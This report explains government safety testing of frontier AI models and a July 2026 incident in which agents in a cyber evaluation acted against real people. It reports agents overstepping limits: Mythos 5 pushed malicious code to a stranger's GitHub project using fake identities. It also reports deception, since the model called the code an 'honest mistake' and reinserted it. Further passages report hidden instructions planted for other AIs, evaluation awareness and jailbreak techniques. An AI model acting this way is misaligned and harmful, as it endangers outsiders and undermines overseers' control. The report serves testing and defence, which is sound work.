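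Testing usually follows a cycle. A developer signs an agreement with the government, whose testers get access to a model and its safeguards. The testers report their findings privately, the developer makes repairs, and the testers attack the repaired version.

### The agreements

On 29 August 2024, the office that later became CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the office would have access to each company's major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements. By the end of the year, the two offices had published joint evaluations of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

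CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms. UK AISI's own agreements include a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft announced the same day as CAISI's.

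By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were unreleased at the time. If all of them came after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month. NIST did not list the evaluations, and the total seems to include some made after release, so CAISI may have examined considerably fewer models before release.

To help with this work, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government who regularly give feedback and may take part in evaluations. CAISI needs them because only people who know the right answer can judge whether a model's advice about a weapon is accurate, and many of them work for agencies that keep the answer secret.

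For the same reason, the agreements allow tests in classified environments, where testers can use secret questions or compare a model's answers with secret documents. Anthropic's filter for questions about nuclear weapons, for example, needed experts with security clearances. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST's weaker wording allows such tests but doesn't promise any, and NIST did not disclose how many of the 40 evaluations were classified.

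### Testing with the safeguards off

If a model refuses every question about making a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it could answer them. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. Both had given government testers much more than these versions, and the table combines the two companies' lists of what they provided.

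| What testers received | What it helps them find out |
|---|---|
| A "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse | What the model can do if its safeguards fail |
| Versions with some safeguards on and others off | Which safeguard an attack defeats |
| Prototypes of new filters | Weaknesses to repair before customers rely on the filter |
| A filter's scores or written reasoning | How close a blocked attack came to succeeding |
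| Internal policies on prohibited requests | Which answers count as failures |
| Accounts exempt from bans | Whether the other safeguards withstand a long attack |

Testers can also use the helpful-only model to judge how much a jailbreak has achieved. Suppose a jailbroken model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. If the helpful-only version answers 42, the jailbreak has unlocked nearly all the correct answers the model can give, but if it answers 90, the safeguards are still blocking more than half of them.

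Testing safeguards separately makes rare failures easier to study. Say that a model's training stops 95% of attacks and a filter stops 95% of the rest. The share that gets through both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Testers who make 300 attempts on the finished product then have about a 47% chance of seeing no successes. With the filter off, they can expect about 15 successes, enough to start seeing which kinds of attack work on the model.

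The multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but an attack that gets past one may well get past the other. Testers therefore also have to attack the whole product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes these end-to-end tests as especially useful. UK AISI found configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation, which testing a single filter would probably have missed.

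Deep access can make a product look weaker to testers than it would to an ordinary attacker. OpenAI points out that UK AISI had tools and information that outsiders lack, and that some of the flaws it found would be much harder for outsiders to discover. This is a fair qualification, but a developer cannot count on the details of a filter staying secret for years.

Removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in a test with some filters disabled took harmful action against real people and organisations.

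### The flaws found in 2025

The most serious published finding concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI got early access, attacked the released version in July 2025, and found two previously unknown flaws. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

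CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block their use. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts behind that figure, but if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who tried twice would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

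Neither half of the attack looked serious by itself. Conventional security testers might have dismissed the two software flaws, and a red team that only wrote prompts would probably not have found them. For the ministry, this kind of attack is worse than the fake marketing email, because an attacker who controlled the agent's session could open other systems as the official without relying on the agent to do the damage.

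OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but customers had been using the product before then. OpenAI did not disclose how long the flaws had existed or whether anyone else had exploited them. Early access had helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but it had not led to a fix before release.

From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that could get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week through the release of both products that summer. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI sorted through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and, in response, fixed software, changed how it enforced its policies and gave its classifiers extra training.

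According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. A universal jailbreak that got past the full system now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and ban the attacker. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so this outcome is inferred rather than observed. The inference is reasonable for an attacker with one account but weaker for an organisation that can obtain many.

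Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters for detecting jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material, and by encoding a harmful request or scattering it among innocent text. The testers also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

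Anthropic fixed the weakness to false claims directly. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards, because blocking only that attack would have left similar ones possible. It did not publish severity ratings or repair times, and the findings do not show that anyone could have used the answers to build a weapon.

### How many hours a jailbreak takes

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a pass or fail result no longer distinguishes one system from another. It also records how long its experts need to break each system's safeguards. Its first trends report, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known technique. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a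 new jailbreak.

Seven hours would put off most casual users, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could easily spare a working day. UK AISI argues that safeguards need not stop such attackers permanently to be worthwhile, because even a delay gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

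The fortyfold rise comes from comparing only two systems on one of the best-defended subjects, and luck affects how quickly anyone finds a jailbreak. Simple, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily on most subjects outside biology. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. UK AISI, too, attributes the differences mainly to company effort, but it does not name the systems, so the ministry cannot use the results to choose between them.

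Expert hours may also become a poorer measure as testers automate the work. In February 2026, two months after the trends report, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, its cost and the number of warnings it triggers probably matter more than expert hours.

A developer can repair a model only while it controls the model. OpenAI could correct ChatGPT Agent for every customer at once. If the ministry runs its own copy of GLM-5.2, Z.ai cannot repair that copy remotely, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version.

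### Findings on the models of autumn 2026

Developers release a model with a system card, a document that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards and includes much of what outside testers found. The government test results in these cards often concern capability. For instance, Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 included results from UK AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks as part of the evidence that the model was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5.

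The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). UK AISI also discussed the model in a post the next month. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended), according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use, which makes good results harder to trust.

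In a narrower measurement, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or whether it makes the model act better or worse. This is a good objection, because a reader who knows only how often the model suspects a test cannot tell how far to discount the result.

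The public evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting shortcut in the test software. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

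Twenty-five days later, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Both tests measured what an agent does on its own initiative while pursuing a task, with no outside attacker involved.

Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on its test does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary. But a buyer who read only the card's opening summary would have had little reason to expect UK AISI's result.

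Results on resistance to hijacking also differed between OpenAI's tests and outside ones, although the outside tester here was Gray Swan, not a government. In OpenAI's tests, the share of planted instructions that worked fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The number of attempts does not explain why OpenAI found a larger improvement. If OpenAI's attempts were independent, its rates would imply about a 44% and 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, a fourteenfold improvement compared with Gray Swan's threefold one. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same family as the one in its tests, which probably explains part of the difference.

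OpenAI also checks new models against the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. These attacks are static, so a good result mainly means that old flaws have not returned.

### Voluntary access, short tests and selective publication

A developer that has agreed to testing before can decline it for a later model. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September 2026, although similar American organisations did get access, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Only approved partners could use the model, which limited the danger to the public, but it had looser safeguards than Anthropic's general products.

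UK AISI was testing Anthropic's models again by the time of Mythos 5.2, but its exclusion showed that it could not require the developer to give it access. Access may also depend on the US government, which had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 in June. A similar restriction could one day keep British testers from a model that its developer was willing to share.

Defenders of voluntary testing can point to how much the companies cooperated. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI and met its staff every week. A law could require a company to submit a model, but could less easily make its engineers explain their filters patiently or prepare a new prototype for the next round of tests. Industry groups also like the present arrangement. The Business Software Alliance, for example, praised CAISI for bringing developers together "on a voluntary basis".

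This defence works only for companies that want to cooperate. A company with poor safeguards has the most to fear from a test and is free to avoid it. OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI to do so. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it would prefer one national set of rules to many state ones, but a stronger national office would still make testing depend less on each company's goodwill.

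The government's commitment can change as well. Axios described the May agreements as a sharp turn for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly forced out after four days.

Short tests can also miss serious flaws. If CAISI had stopped work when it first judged the ChatGPT Agent flaws harmless, it would have missed the attack that worked half the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that long collaborations find more than single evaluations. Executive Order 14409 provides for a 30-day access window for models whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold. Whether a month is long enough depends on the safeguards and the size of the team. If the seven hours that UK AISI's experts needed rose fortyfold again, one expert would need 280 hours, or about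 seven working weeks.

Testers can finish sooner by adding people or using automated attacks. They can also keep working after release, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but customers are then exposed to any flaw not yet found. Limited computing power can also affect the results of capability tests. UK AISI found that agents' measured ability changes when testers raise the usual limits on computation, so a quick or cheap test can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

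The developers also control much of what the public learns. CAISI's statement on the 2025 work, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025), is three paragraphs long, describes none of the flaws and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does much the same. Nearly all the detail therefore comes from the companies whose products had the flaws.

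The companies' accounts are more candid than one might expect. OpenAI, for example, volunteered that government testers could take over a user's session half the time. But the companies could choose which details to include. OpenAI gave a repair time for the two flaws it fixed within a day but none for the dozen or more reports from UK AISI.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired protects users. After the repair, there is much less reason to withhold how severe the flaw was or when it was found and repaired. Software companies routinely publish this information about ordinary security flaws without explaining how to exploit them. Model developers could do the same for weaknesses that government testers find, so that a ministry could see which companies repair serious flaws quickly.

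Government testers can also publish their own findings. UK AISI's post on Astra was unflattering to a company that UK AISI depends on for access, which is some evidence that this dependence has not stopped it from publishing unfavorable findings. A government department may not have to wait for such posts, because UK AISI tests models partly to inform government, and officials from other American agencies can join CAISI's evaluations through TRAINS. The ministry's security staff could therefore ask their own government's testers what they know about a model before connecting it to the mail.

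## A security test that reached real people: the UK incident of July 2026

UK AISI measures hacking skill with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must find a protected piece of data. In late July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' anti-hacking filters off, to measure their full ability. In ten of those runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

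UK AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. None of the people they targeted had agreed to take part in a test.

### An attack on a stranger's project

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers develop code together, and looked for the source. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model chose a project whose developer had no connection with the exercise. The model attempted a supply-chain attack by proposing a change to the project that contained malicious code.

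The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so Mythos 5 created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to put the malicious code back. It kept going until the run reached its text limit.

The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. But it believes that several came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

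Agents also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Some planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find, which is agent hijacking with an agent as the attacker. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

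Because of those leftovers, the runs were not independent, which makes the results harder to interpret. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs in total. If each had about nine, zero incidents would be compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate measured for Mythos 5. The July runs are therefore weak evidence about whether those five models were safer.

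### Why the agents went so far

UK AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools and do what a capable human attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Some of the tasks also contained a mistake. XenoSpectrum explains that the instructions prohibited agents from using the network that the intended solution required, so an agent that obeyed them could not win. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards more transgressive methods. However, some agents targeted outsiders even with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.

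Nobody was watching the runs live. The conduct began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring detected it on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. A monitor built for the evaluation might have stopped the agents up to three days earlier.

Finally, UK AISI's technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, states that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". The institute had not thought such instructions necessary for models that developers had already trained to behave well.

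The missing instruction is probably the weakest of the four explanations. In ten runs with the faulty task, Mythos 5 was explicitly forbidden to use a particular network, but it tried to attack through that network in seven of them.

### Three ways to reach the internet

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can affect. UK AISI stresses that the agents in the July incident did not escape their sandbox, because they used an internet connection that UK AISI had deliberately given them. It found that no agent tried to break out or attack UK AISI's other systems. XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them. The two accounts are compatible if that computer was inside the sandbox, but an agent trying to gain more control of its own machine is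 still a warning sign.

Calling the incident an escape would point to the wrong repair. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference while the connection was open.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the models got past network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and compromised four services in all.

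Anthropic's agents reached the internet by accident. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left a connection open, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

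Anthropic found these three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but the first search shows how easily a company can overlook relevant transcripts.

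### What Mythos 5 believed

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and often stated that they were simulated. When UK AISI first reported the incident, it could not tell whether the model believed this, and so had made a serious factual mistake, or had knowingly attacked a real person.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run. On a long task, an agent's record grows too large for the model to process, so software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and made as many as 16 edits to it, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task, with a simulator generating every response it received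 so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour hardly changed. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

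That last result is also weak because the summary now contradicted itself, and because an operator would normally put such an order in the task instructions, where a model might take it more seriously. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, not only Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

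Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments of this kind than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let it carry on.

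The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks. The one-sidedness is some evidence for this, but they knew the maintainer was real when they listed the 15 kinds of invalid argument, and a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. They also lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Evidence that the maintainer was real changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did, so a mistaken belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These findings do not establish what Mythos 5 believed in July, however, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour, and some models noticed that the replays were simulated.

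### The same test on eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the behaviour was a one-off. Each gave the agent a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts, and tested whether the agent would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
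| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros look rather different given the reasons in the last column. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack seemed difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where attacking is easier, or if it were better at hacking.

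Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Both explanations could be true, and these data cannot separate their effects.

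The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool responses were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, but the attacks were still outside its instructions.

### What the institute changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that AISI had made three promised changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations.

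The institute no longer grants internet access by default, and staff must now justify it. Monitoring built for the evaluations runs while the agents work and is meant to flag or block actions outside the task. The institute also designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It had promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning may miss this kind of conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model had reasoned its way to a justification. Such a justification cannot affect an alert based on what leaves the network, and an alert of that kind exposed the July incident.

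### Ten voluntary practices

In October 2026, CAISI (by then officially CAISSI), the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits, and a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

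The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a fake marketing email makes the ministry's agent hide a deadline, that does not count, because somebody instructed the agent to do it. Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project was a control incident, even though UK AISI had never explicitly stated the limits.

The table sets the ten practices beside what happened in July and afterwards.

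| Stage | Practice | UK AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Open internet access |
| Prepare | 2. Build readiness among staff and across the organisation | Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | General monitoring only, which raised the alarm on the fourth day |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | No monitor built for this evaluation |
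| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Review of all 122 runs by software and experts |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Runs ended and machines isolated |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | About two months before most tests resumed |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | GitHub helped remove what the agents had left and notify users |
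| Report | 9. Notify government | UK AISI is itself a government body |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | First report a week after the alert |

UK AISI responded well once it noticed the problem, but its worst failures were in preparation and detection. The detailed advice on preparation addresses several of these failures. Testers should give agents clear limits, restrict connections to an approved list where possible, and block unintended communication between agents. They should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.

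The practices are voluntary, and the agencies still plan to develop a common scale for the severity of incidents. Until they do, each organisation has to decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to report. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists updating the agency's general guidance on responding to cyber incidents as a next step.

In November, Australia published *Securing AI testing environments*, its own guidance for tests in which safeguards may be reduced or disabled. It advises testers to practise emergency shutdowns and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The replays of the Mythos 5 run support that warning.

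### Realistic tests and the people outside them

A test with every restriction in place can make a dangerous model look harmless, but removing restrictions exposes outsiders to the model's full ability. More runs make the measurement more precise but also create more chances of harm. If each run of Mythos 5 had an independent 21% chance of reaching outsiders, ten runs would have a 90% chance of reaching them at least once.

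Some of this conflict is avoidable. UK AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools, but testers can copy tools to a local server beforehand. Limiting agents to an approved list of websites also helps, but GitHub would be an obvious entry, and an agent that can post there can reach strangers. Testers would need to let agents download from such a site without letting them write to it.

OpenAI has chosen much stricter isolation and will no longer give its frontier models internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company has built offline environments for both training and evaluation, and had its strongest models attack their boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet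 and communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. The models that most need testing for hacking skill are therefore also the hardest to contain, which is why experts interviewed by Alspach suggest testing them on systems with no outside connection.

Testers who isolate a model completely must imitate the internet, and the model may detect the imitation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. A model may also mistake a real network for an imitation, as Anthropic's models did after being told that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model has stated that its surroundings are fake.

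An isolated test can measure most hacking skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, nearly as well as a test connected to the internet. It reveals less about how an agent would treat strangers online, but testers should not use real strangers to find out. UK AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

The ministry would face a smaller version of the same problem if it hired a red team to attack its mail agent. Invented messages in test mailboxes do little harm as long as the agent cannot reply to real addresses.

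### What publication made possible

UK AISI published its first account on 4 August, while it was still unsure what the agents had believed. The account described the mistakes in the tasks and the lack of live monitoring, which was embarrassing for an institute that advises others on how to test safely. Other testers could then check their own set-ups for the same faults without first having a similar incident.

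OpenAI's disclosure had already shown how useful this can be. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days later, and two of the three organisations it then contacted had not known that a model had been in their systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also scanned its own tests and by the end of August had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Its president testified at a Senate hearing on such incidents in September, and his testimony was published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

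Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' products. That is harder to believe of the British case, because UK AISI has no model to sell and the incident made it look careless.

The institute and Anthropic shared their findings but published separate analyses on 23 October. Only a few researchers at the two organisations could study the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. UK AISI has been sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which would be the first by an organisation that neither ran the test nor made the model.

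## Nuclear weapons knowledge: a test that needed classified experts

Since 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, has tested whether Anthropic's Claude models give away dangerous information about nuclear weapons. UK AISI could show METR what its agents had done, but NNSA cannot tell even Anthropic everything it finds. NNSA and Anthropic still built a filter together, and they have described how they did it in more detail than anyone has for another test of this kind.

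### Why neither side could do it alone

A chatbot asked about weapons design might produce two pages of confidently worded text that is accurate and dangerous, accurate but available in any library, or wrong. Only someone who knows the secret facts can reliably tell which. Anthropic's ordinary staff do not know them, and the company does not conduct nuclear tests.

NNSA's experts can judge the model's answer, but they can't tell Anthropic which parts are right or wrong. Marking a paragraph right would confirm a secret, and marking one wrong would narrow the possibilities.

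The same physics underlies nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by having Claude refuse everything nuclear, but Claude would then have turned away engineering students, doctors and people who want to discuss arms control.

The agency also lacked knowledge of what people ask Claude, and Anthropic did not want to give a national security agency its users' conversations.

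### From secret tests to a list the company could use

Anthropic's formal partnership with the NNSA began in February 2024, and testing began that April. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes how NNSA experts attacked Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether people could misuse the models. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading model had been used in a top secret environment. Both models were already available to the public, so the tests were not used to decide whether to release them.

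After about a year, NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to receive it.

Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier. To check it, they used example prompts from NNSA to generate several hundred artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

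The table shows how much each party learned.

| Information | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret facts needed to judge an answer | Has them | Does not | Does not |
| Results of the classified tests | In full | General metrics and guidance | None |
| Risk indicators | Wrote them | Received them | Their purpose |
| Artificial prompts | Gave examples, checked labels | Generated them | Rough number |
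| Filter's test results | Received them | Has them | Summary percentages |
| Users' conversations | None used in the tests | Has them | A few general descriptions |

The list could leave the classified setting because a person can recognise a suspicious question without knowing the answer. Similarly, a customs officer can hold a shipment of listed goods without knowing what someone might build with them. If the ministry wanted a contractor to stop its mail agent from discussing a secret project, its officials could list the warning signs, and the contractor could build the filter without learning the project's details.

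Even a list of this kind would tell anyone who read it which signs to avoid. Entries that are harmless on their own might also reveal a secret when combined, a problem that worried the Pentagon's Task Force Lima. NNSA therefore had to decide how much detail it could safely include, and any detail it left out could make the filter less precise.

Another limit of the filter comes from the list. The filter classifies a conversation by what it appears to be about and cannot detect whether Claude's answer was correct. It might flag a clumsy question that Claude answered with nonsense and miss an innocent-looking one whose answer would alarm an expert.

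### What the 96% measured

Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025 and reported that the filter detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These percentages reveal the mix of prompts. If h is the share that were worrying, then

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962,

so h is 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 worrying ones, of which the filter missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 81 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%.

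As with the backdoor detectors, even a much lower false-alarm rate could leave false alarms far outnumbering correct ones in real use, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless. If 100 in every million conversations were worrying and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 95 correct ones.

The overall accuracy of 96.2%, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in its headline, is the least useful of the three numbers. A filter that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate in the test, and one that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate in the imaginary million conversations.

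The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios corrected *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) because the story had described the missed 5.2% as harmless conversations that the filter wrongly flagged. Misses are more serious because they let through people who may want a weapon, whereas wrong flags would inconvenience some students.

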